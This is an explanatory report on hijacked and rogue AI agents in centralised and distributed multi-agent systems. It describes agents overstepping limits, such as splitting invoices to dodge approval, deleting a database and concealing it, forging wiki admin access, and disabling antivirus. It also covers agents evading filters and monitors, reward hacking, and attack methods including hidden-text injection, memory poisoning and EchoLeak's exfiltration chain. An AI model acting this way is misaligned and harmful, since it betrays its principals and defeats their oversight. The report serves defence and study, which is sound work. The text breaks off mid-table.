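# Rogue and Hijacked AI Agents in Centralised and Distributed Systems

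## What are rogue and hijacked agents, and what makes a system centralised or distributed?

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers' questions, and the access agents need for this work also lets them do damage. A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has steered to serve the outsider's ends. A rogue agent acts against the instructions or interests of the people it works for without an outsider steering it. Both threats change when several agents work together, because one agent's output becomes another's input, and because somebody has to decide which agents may exchange messages, which may spend money or delete files, and who is responsible for them.

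### The agent loop, principals and authority

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts a model as an agent only if it is surrounded by two kinds of software, a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, and observes the outcome, which the harness feeds back as input to the next plan. The scaffold supplies the tools, files, memory and web access.

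The loop matters for security because an agent can act on a mistake and then base further decisions on the result. When a standalone model produces something false or harmful, the output often has no further effect unless a person or another program acts on it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces how a malicious input spreads through an agent. The input alters the agent's reasoning, and the resulting decision triggers a tool. The tool changes a file or an account, and the agent then treats the changed record as fact when making its next decision.

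Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They make no claim about understanding or intent. "Aim" can be used in the same way, to mean the outcome towards which an agent's actions tend.

The running example is a manufacturer whose purchasing department runs four agents. A buyer types in a request for 200 air filters for no more than £12,000, to be delivered by the end of the month. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to the other agents and combines their results. The web reader opens suppliers' pages and reports prices, stock and bank details. The emailer writes to suppliers and reads their replies. The payment agent pays invoices from the company's account, under a rule that any purchase above £10,000 needs a manager's approval.

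The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Here that is the company, and the buyer speaks for it. The orchestrator gives the payment agent its orders but is not its principal; it hands on the company's wishes, and it can hand on no more permission than the company gave. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "originating principal" for the party at the head of such a chain of delegation, and lists among the dangers an agent that exploits its place in the chain to exceed the authority the chain should confer. (Some security papers use "principal" for the agents themselves, which can confuse anyone who reads across the literature.)

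Authority is what an agent is permitted and able to do: its tools, its credentials and its right to delegate. Permission and ability can differ. The payment agent has the bank credentials to pay £11,400 at once, but it lacks permission to do so until a manager agrees. The web reader has neither the credentials nor the permission, but a false account number in its report can still lead to a payment. A list of which agents hold which passwords therefore understates what each agent can cause.

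### Four cases, sorted by where the aim comes from

Rogue and hijacked agents differ in where their deviating aim comes from. Suppose a supplier's web page contains white text on a white background that tells any AI system reading the page to report a different bank account. A company's agent reads the page and follows the text as if its principal had written it, so the company sends its payment to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the agent is hijacked because the aim came from whoever planted the text.

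In June 2025 researchers demonstrated something close to this in commercial software. A crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user never clicked on the malicious content. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, lists this case, called EchoLeak, as a demonstrated weakness rather than realised harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

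A payment agent can also go rogue when the web page is clean. Suppose the 200 filters cost £11,400, the manager is on holiday and the deadline is close. The agent pays the invoice in two instalments of £5,700, each under the approval limit. No outsider asked for this. The agent is rogue because its actions furthered the task at the expense of a company rule. The definition does not require malice or a grand scheme, so an agent that dodges an approval step meets it, as does one that empties the account.

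In a third case, the emailer makes an error, which falls under neither threat. It reads "200 filters" as "200 boxes of filters" and orders ten times too many. The company loses money, perhaps more than in the other two cases, but the emailer was trying to carry out the order as it had read it, and correcting that reading is enough to correct its behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, also excludes ordinary model errors and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

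The line between error and rogue conduct is unclear in practice. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) attributes the start of the incident to a maintenance task that the agent had hallucinated, and cites Replit's chief executive for the claim that the agent then hid the deletion and lied about it. Hallucinating the task looks like an error, but deleting the database against a standing instruction looks like rogue conduct, as does the concealment, if the chief executive's account is right. A workable test is whether the agent had the relevant instruction available and worked around it. The payment agent meets this test because of its two instalments, and the emailer does not.

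This blur also affects the counts. Kumar and colleagues class 92 of their 487 records as safety failures, where no adversary supplied a trigger, and in 87 of those somebody suffered a real consequence. The class includes plain malfunctions, including control failures in physical machines, as well as broken rules, so 92 is not a count of rogue agents. The catalogue covers only what people chose to disclose, so it gives no failure rate. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

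The last case is the poisoned web page again, seen from the orchestrator's side. The reader delivers its report in the usual format, including an account number. The orchestrator passes the number on, and the payment agent pays that account. Both are honest in the sense security researchers use, meaning that they do their assigned work faithfully. The payment agent is still trying to pay the supplier but has been given the wrong account number. To both of them, the reader looks like an agent that has gone rogue, and its message doesn't show whether a web page or something in its own training caused the false report. The reader still counts as hijacked, because the term depends on the cause. The cause hardly matters to someone trying to stop the next payment, because the first step either way is to cut the reader off. The term "faulty agent" covers both kinds where the difference doesn't matter.

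### How others use the words

Usage outside these definitions varies widely. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. It lists Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Rogue Agents (ASI10) separately, which suggests the same division made above. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, supports that impression. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario illustrate ASI01 with hidden prompts and EchoLeak, and ASI10 with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and the Replit deletion. They mention no outside attacker under ASI10.

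A month later, though, Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the list, presented a broader version. One of his slides defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals. That slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so its wording may predate the final list, but another slide in the same talk lists repeated injections and compromised components as causes, alongside behavioural drift. OWASP's material therefore contains both a narrow and a broad reading, and other writers have used one or the other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the risk as "rogue agent misalignment", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as "compromised or misaligned agents".

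*Rogue agents*, a training page from the security company Snyk, offers a way to reconcile them. There, the rogue-agent category covers what an agent does once nobody can rely on its behaviour, whatever caused the change, and other categories cover the initial intrusion. On this reading, ASI01 and ASI10 are stages that one event can pass through, and the poisoned web reader could fall under both.

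Classifying agents by behaviour leaves out the cause, as an example invented by Snyk shows. An agent that indexes a company's documents finds a poisoned memo, written like ordinary product guidance, which recommends broader coverage and treats reader engagement as the best sign of value. The agent adopts the advice and keeps following it. Over time it pulls in files from outside its approved folders and ranks security advisories, which few people open, so low that staff can no longer find them. Investigators find no exploit and no breach of policy. Snyk calls the agent rogue. Classified by cause, it is hijacked if an outsider planted the memo. If a well-meaning employee had written the same memo years before, for human readers, the agent would behave identically but there would be no attacker to look for. The company would need to find out how a planted memo got in and what else came with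 it, whereas the employee's memo would require it to rewrite the agent's instructions or change the model.

The other reason to keep the causes apart is that tests for hijacking can miss rogue behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent, a widely used suite of 1,054 test cases, with their catalogue and found that every case places an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. A payment agent could pass all of them and still split the invoice. The security literature also concentrates on attacks. Baek and colleagues list goal hijacking separately from reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measured criterion for success but violates its intent. However, their survey includes deceptive misalignment only where somebody has induced it, implanted it or could exploit it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that classifications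 by type of attack misclassify failures that involve no adversary, and proposes the name "agentic insider threat" for an agent that picked up a subtly wrong goal in training. That term is narrower than "rogue agent" as defined here, which covers the payment agent because it broke the rule, whether or not it learned a wrong goal in training. Pressure from the deadline may be enough to explain what it did.

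### Where an adversary starts

A hijacking involves an attacker, whose starting position matters. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four such positions.

An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, like the owner of the poisoned web page. A user-level adversary comes in through an authorised interface, such as someone with a stolen login for the purchasing system, or a buyer who asks it to pay a firm he secretly owns. The buyer is a company insider, but he counts as an adversary because the company is the principal and he is steering its agents against it. A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents, for instance because the company rented its emailer from a dishonest vendor. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the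 coordinator, the shared records, the message router, or the monitoring and defence software.

Yang and colleagues point out that two attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, shared records, tools or delegated authority. An attacker can also gain some of the abilities of another position. The owner of the web page starts outside the system, but once the reader follows the hidden text, the owner can shape messages that the orchestrator accepts, as a member adversary can from the beginning. The owner still has only some of a member's abilities, because they can act only through text the reader happens to open.

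Rogue agents fit this scheme awkwardly, since there is no adversary to place. The positions still help in judging how far the damage could reach. A rogue payment agent occupies the same position as a member adversary, and a rogue orchestrator the same position as an infrastructure adversary.

### Star, chain, tree and mesh

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They consulted Australian and other industry contacts and found few systems that organisations had deliberately built this way by mid-2026. The main exception is coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts several worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Otherwise, agents tend to interact by accident, when different employees' assistants use the same documents, calendars or code.

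A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. In a star, every other agent exchanges messages only with a central hub. The purchasing system as described is a star, with the orchestrator as its hub. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, so the reader would find a supplier, then the emailer would negotiate, and then the payment agent would pay. A tree has layers. For example, a head orchestrator might direct one supervisor for purchasing and another for logistics, each with its own workers. A star is a tree with only one layer below the top. In a mesh, every agent can message every other.

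The differences between these layouts grow quickly with the number of agents. A star, a chain or a tree of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is 3 links against 6 for the four purchasing agents, and 19 against 190 for twenty agents. The mesh needs more links, but messages travel a shorter distance in it. A message between the two most distant agents crosses one link in a mesh, two in a star and *n* − 1 in a chain, which means 19 handovers for twenty agents. In a tree, the longest route is at most twice the number of layers below the top. The hijacked reader can therefore send its false account number straight to the payment agent in a mesh. In a star, the number has to pass through the orchestrator, which might check it, but the orchestrator is also the one agent whose failure affects all the others.

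A diagram of the message links can mislead, however, because agents can also pass information through shared files. Suppose the reader agent saves false bank details in a supplier file and the payment agent looks them up there. The details reach the payment agent without passing through the orchestrator, although the diagram still shows a star. Reid and colleagues count reading and writing a shared file system as a link like any other, which seems right. Some systems also change their links while they run, as agents join, leave or change roles.

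### Three things "centralised" can mean

Baek and colleagues warn that topology alone does not determine security, because two systems with the same pattern of links may handle identity, authority and shared records differently. The word "centralised" is ambiguous because it can refer to who passes messages, who holds authority, or who governs the agents, meaning which organisation sets their rules and can switch them off. Yang and colleagues treat communication topology, the placement of authority, and membership and trust as separate dimensions of a system. Reid and colleagues base their whole framework on governance, with tiers for agents under one organisation, under an agreement among several organisations, and in open environments where nobody is in charge.

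The purchasing system can be centralised in one sense and distributed in another:

| Version of the purchasing system | Messages | Authority | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator relays everything; only the payment agent can pay, and it checks each payee against its own list | Centralised | Distributed | Centralised |
| The four agents message each other freely; one credential service approves or refuses every action | Distributed | Centralised | Centralised |
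| The orchestrator relays everything and holds all passwords; outside firms run the reader and the emailer | Centralised | Centralised | Distributed |
| The payment agent deals directly with suppliers' own sales agents over the internet | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed |

Without the first version's check against a separate list, the payment agent would pay whomever the orchestrator named. The orchestrator could then use the bank account without holding the password, so authority that appears distributed in the design would in effect be centralised in the orchestrator. Yang and colleagues make the general point that an attack's impact depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and what authority the attacker can use through them.

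People often confuse these senses. One of Sotiropoulos's slides shows "multi-agent systems", in which a central agent assigns the tasks, beside "distributed multi-agent" systems, in which third parties' agents and tools connect over the internet. The two differ in how messages travel and in who owns the agents, and a company could change either without the other. From here on, "centralised" describes a design in which a single coordinator passes the messages and assigns the work, and "distributed" describes one in which agents deal with each other directly and none directs the whole system. These terms don't cover authority or governance, which are named separately where they are at issue.

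Yang and colleagues observe that these features often change together, and ask that controlled comparisons isolate one feature where possible and report the others. An experimenter who turns the star into a mesh and also gives all four agents the bank password may well record more stolen money, but won't be able to tell which change caused the increase.

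## How does an outsider take control of an agent?

An outsider can take control of an agent by writing something that the agent will read. A language model receives its instructions as text, in the same input as the web pages, emails and files it works on. Developers mark which parts come from whom and train models to put the principal's instructions first, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, describes hijacking as the latest version of an old weakness, in which software doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

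Older software can often protect itself by checking the format of its input. A database, for example, can require that a field contain a date or a number and reject everything else. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this kind of check doesn't work for natural language, which has no fixed format. A purchasing agent has to act on some of the sentences it reads, such as a supplier's delivery terms, and a format check can't distinguish those from a planted instruction to change the bank account.

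### The confused deputy

Suppose the manufacturer gives all four purchasing jobs to a single agent, which reads suppliers' pages, writes the emails and pays the invoices. A thief has no access to the company's bank account, but the agent does. If the thief uses a web page to get the agent to order a payment, the bank pays because the request is valid and comes from an authorised party.

Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because it holds authority on one party's behalf and ends up using it for another. The bank's check correctly confirms that the request comes from the company's agent, but it doesn't cover where the idea for the payment came from, so a stronger password would change nothing. In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches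 it. The possible damage then depends on the agent's authority. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic singles out agents that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf, because an attacker can use the first ability to find secrets and the second to send them away.

### Routes into a single agent

Indirect prompt injection requires the least from the attacker, who only has to control some content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a product review. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since instructions planted on a public page can affect every agent that opens it. The effect normally lasts for one session, because the instructions are gone once the agent restarts with an empty input. However, the agent can read them again if it revisits the page, and restarting doesn't reverse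 what it has already done, such as sending a payment to the attacker.

Poisoned memory has a longer effect, which lasts until somebody finds the planted entry and deletes it. Many agents save notes for later sessions or search a collection of company documents, and an attacker who can get text into either store can influence later tasks. An ordinary injection can be enough if it leads the agent to save the attacker's text as a note. The purchasing agent might record that a supplier has changed banks, then pay the wrong account next month, after the thief has cleaned up the web page. An investigator who looked only at what the agent read on the day of the payment would find nothing wrong. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as their example of memory poisoning.

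An attacker can use malicious tools and packages to control part of the software around the model, such as a plugin or a code library. The attacker may not need to deceive the model, because the malicious code can run as soon as the agent installs or calls it. The attacker keeps control while the component stays installed, and can regain it through a poisoned update. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a summary of six months of attacks by the company's own security testers, explains that coding agents are exposed because they routinely install packages, so a second model that reviews their commands tends to let installations through.

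Finally, an attacker can steal or borrow the agent's credentials. An attacker who copies the agent's access token can use it without the agent. Borrowing credentials by acting through the agent is easier. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised person on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access. Stolen credentials work until they expire or the company revokes them, and borrowed ones work until the company restricts who can use the agent.

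### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an injection causes damage. Aim Security, which found it, had a working demonstration in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the steps of the attack.

The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malware. It contains instructions for Copilot, but they read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a person, and Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions let them through. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searches for relevant material and retrieves both the email and internal files, which puts the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same input.

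Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The hidden instructions led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which meant sending its address to a server. Another safeguard allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

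This is another example of the confused deputy, because the attacker had no account at the company and Copilot read the files with the employee's permissions. A review of Copilot's tools would not have revealed the danger, because the data leaked when the employee's software displayed the answer.

Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same analysis describes a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. In that attack, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it.

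### How often attacks succeed

CAISI's tests of January 2025 are dated, but they exposed a problem that remains: testing an agent only against existing attacks can understate how easily it can be hijacked. CAISI's staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that had not been used to develop it.

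*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 newer models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave the user a final answer that hid it. Participants hijacked every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use.

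Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for the models of mid-2026, partly because other developers published less. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents that spring, Anthropic's gave rates for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI's gave a single score against known attacks, and Google's gave no figures for injection. Google DeepMind researchers have since reported much harsher tests in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 attacking agents on each scenario. The agents shared notes and revised their attempts after seeing how each had scored, up to 320 times in all.

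| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Hijacked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks, reused (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Contest attacks, reused (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, with input checks | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
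| Web browsing (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Web browsing (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5, with input and action checks | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Attacking swarm (Kurakin and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 34 of 100 scenarios, up to 320 attempts |
| Attacking swarm (Kurakin and colleagues) | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | not given | 99 of 100 scenarios each, up to 320 attempts |

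The rows are not a ranking. Anthropic itself ran the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's public service, and the contest attacks were written before either model came out. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs around Gemini. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring request, so that a model couldn't resist an attack just by recognising that the action was dangerous. Their test measures only whether the model obeys text it should treat as data, not whether a thief could empty an account.

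How well an agent resists an attack depends heavily on the strength of the attacker. When the older Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87. A good score today may therefore not hold once attackers have better models.

Anthropic argues that real attackers face a harder task than its testers because they don't know the system and repeated attempts risk detection. That is a fair point, but attackers may not need to know the system well. CAISI found that attacks developed in one simulated workplace also succeeded in three others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that contest attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

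### Why repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who can send emails for free can therefore raise a 2% chance of success per email to about 64% by sending 50 of them (1 − 0.98^50).

Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. One reason for the gap is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other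 half. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 44% of scenarios, rather than the 64% the formula predicts.

How easily an attacker can take control also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in one coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. A company therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed against the kind of work its agent does, over as many attempts as an attacker can make.

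Dependence between attempts can also help attackers. If thousands of companies run the same agent, a message that works on one has a good chance of working on many others.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train models on examples of attacks and reward them for carrying on with the original task. OpenAI generates attacks automatically with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections while it trains other models to resist them. In direct injection, the attacker addresses the model itself. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

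Measured losses in usefulness have been small so far. OpenAI found no change in GPT-5.6 Sol's capability scores or in how often it refused legitimate requests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training had made Gemini more resistant without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks. Both developers were assessing their own products, but their findings agree, and it would be easy to notice if a model refused everything.

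A more serious limit of training is that it doesn't cover every kind of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but the reused contest attacks, which hide in material the agent reads, succeeded against it on 3.1% of single attempts in Anthropic's test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 without added safeguards, attacks succeeded on 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in web browsing. More examples don't necessarily help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

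Some defences leave the model unchanged and add reminders to its input. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and another defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the attacker could adapt to the defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both. Resisting a list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

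Separate checking programs do better, at least in Anthropic's tests. The company's input checks inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% on similar scenarios, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful injections in 720 runs of Claude Code's auto mode, but that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack contained no request for anything harmful, so there was no suspicious instruction to detect.

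### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the attacker's instructions and to design the software to limit the damage. The purchasing agent could fix its plan from the buyer's request before it opens any web page. Software outside the model could then label everything from the web as untrusted and prevent labelled text from determining the payee. The hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the software would block the payment. This approach is called information-flow control because it tracks where data came from and controls where it may go. Microsoft's FIDES uses it, and Kurakin and colleagues group FIDES with CaMeL, another design that builds security into the system around the model.

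An agent sometimes has good reason to act on what it reads. A supplier may really have changed banks, or may reply that the filters are out of stock and suggest a substitute. If the software blocks every such change, a person has to step in. Reddy and Gujral propose isolating outside emails from Copilot's internal material, but acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Google's defences for Gemini include user confirmation, which leaves the agent more options but takes up the user's time. Restrictions like these take little away from an agent that only summarises documents but a lot from one that negotiates with strangers.

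Simpler limits help too. NVIDIA recommends blocking outgoing network connections by default, restricting who can talk to the agent, and giving it access tokens that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. Where a company had blocked outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers worked more slowly and less reliably, but they could still often get passwords out because the agent could read them and would reveal them in the chat. Keeping passwords where the agent can't read them prevents this.

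Unlike a trained model, fixed rules can't be swayed by persuasive wording, but they can be incomplete. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's fixed list of approved domains through a service that the list allowed. Limits on an agent's actions also don't stop an attacker from supplying false facts. If a web page gives the wrong delivery date, the agent may choose the wrong supplier without breaking any rule. In a larger system, an orchestrator can then pass the error on because nothing indicates that it is wrong.

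## Why do agents act against their principals when no attacker is involved?

The payment agent that split an £11,400 invoice to stay under the approval limit had read no hidden instructions. It could have done this for several reasons, and the company needs to know which before choosing a remedy. Retraining might help if the agent had learned to game a score. If it was only stuck waiting for approval, a second manager who can approve payments might be enough.

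Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected after one of the 2026 incidents that "going rogue" suggests a system with a mind or motive of its own. His comment, published by the science news site Scimex, is a fair criticism of the everyday phrase, but "rogue" as defined here does not require such a motive.

### Four mechanisms

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If they score an agent by how many invoices the records show as paid, it can learn to mark invoices as paid without paying them.

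An agent can get around a rule because it keeps trying to finish its task after something blocks the permitted way of doing it. The payment agent might ask for approval, get an automatic reply that the manager is away, and only then split the invoice.

An agent's goal can also conflict with what its principal wants. Suppose the company tells the orchestrator to spend as little as possible on filters, and the orchestrator then reads an email saying the managers have chosen a more expensive supplier. If it holds back the order, it serves the goal the company gave it but defies the company's decision.

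Finally, an agent could have a concealed aim, meaning it works towards an outcome nobody asked for while appearing to do only its job. Concealment alone is weak evidence of such an aim, since the payment agent might hide the split invoice only because disclosure would stop the payment.

More than one of these mechanisms could explain the same two payments of £5,700. Investigators can learn more by changing one condition and rerunning the task.

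| Mechanism | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | In training, score the actual payment instead of the record | False entries become rarer |
| Persistence | Provide a permitted route, such as a deputy who can approve the payment | The agent stops splitting invoices |
| Goal conflict | Have the managers choose the cheapest supplier | The orchestrator places the order |
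| Concealed aim | Vary only the signs that somebody is watching | Misconduct appears mainly when the agent seems unobserved, and serves the same outcome in unrelated tasks |

The mechanisms overlap in practice. Training that rewards finished tasks, regardless of how the agent finishes them, could also make an agent more persistent when it is stuck. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers can also struggle to identify the cause even with full access to their systems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that after two agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring in October, OpenAI couldn't yet say whether they had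 followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

Concealed aims are the hardest to test for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that no test before deployment can detect what it calls an "agentic insider threat", because such an agent by definition behaves correctly under evaluation. But a real agent may not fit that definition. It would have to recognise every test to behave well in all of them, and models in the 2026 incidents often misjudged whether they were being tested.

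In June 2025, Anthropic tested how agents behave in conflicts with their employers. Agents built on 16 leading models assisted with corporate espionage or engaged in blackmail, according to *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 report by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. With so many models involved, a quirk of one developer's training is unlikely to explain the result. Irregular also cites Anthropic's work on reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a higher score. Examples of this cheating in the training data were one possible source of wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's attempts to counter the problem worked only partly, and the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A model that learned to falsify payment records could therefore also misbehave in a job that has no score to game.

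### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's own experiments concern persistence. Its researchers built a working network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave agents routine jobs there. They didn't tell the agents to attack anything or mention security.

In one experiment, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer was in a restricted report on the company's internal wiki. An analyst agent tried to open the report, was denied access, and told the lead agent, its orchestrator, that it couldn't complete the task. The lead agent kept telling it to succeed. In some runs, the lead agent claimed that the board was furious, which neither its instructions nor the user's request had mentioned, and ordered the analyst to exploit any weakness. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's software, forged administrator access, and delivered the restricted information.

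The analyst at first acted correctly, trying the permitted route and reporting the obstacle. It broke in only after the lead agent rejected that report. This sequence fits persistence better than a concealed aim. It also means the cause lay partly in how the two agents worked together, so a test of the analyst alone might not have revealed it.

The other two experiments are less clear-cut because they began with a malicious user. In one, the user asked a backup agent to download a file containing malware, and the antivirus software blocked it. In the run that Irregular describes, the agent found an administrator password in an unrelated file, used it to turn off the antivirus software and completed the download. In the other experiment, a user falsely claimed that management had approved a social media post containing a password. A filter blocked the post, and in some runs the two agents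 writing it worked together to disguise the password until the filter missed it. Both users had a harmful aim, but nobody asked the agents to defeat the company's protections.

Irregular gives no success rates, but says that the backup agent was likely to refuse once the antivirus software had intervened, and that the agent reviewing the post refused to publish the password in most runs. The experiments show that these agents can act against a company's defences during office work, but not how often they do.

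### Tests that reached real systems

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Developers often switch off the filters that would block such work in a public product. In 2026 several of these exercises reached real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six that led to break-ins at three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case that also involved Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents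 internet access so that they could download tools.

| Agent | Instructions | What it could reach | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Find the flag; you have no internet access; no limits on where to look | The internet, by mistake | Took a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data |
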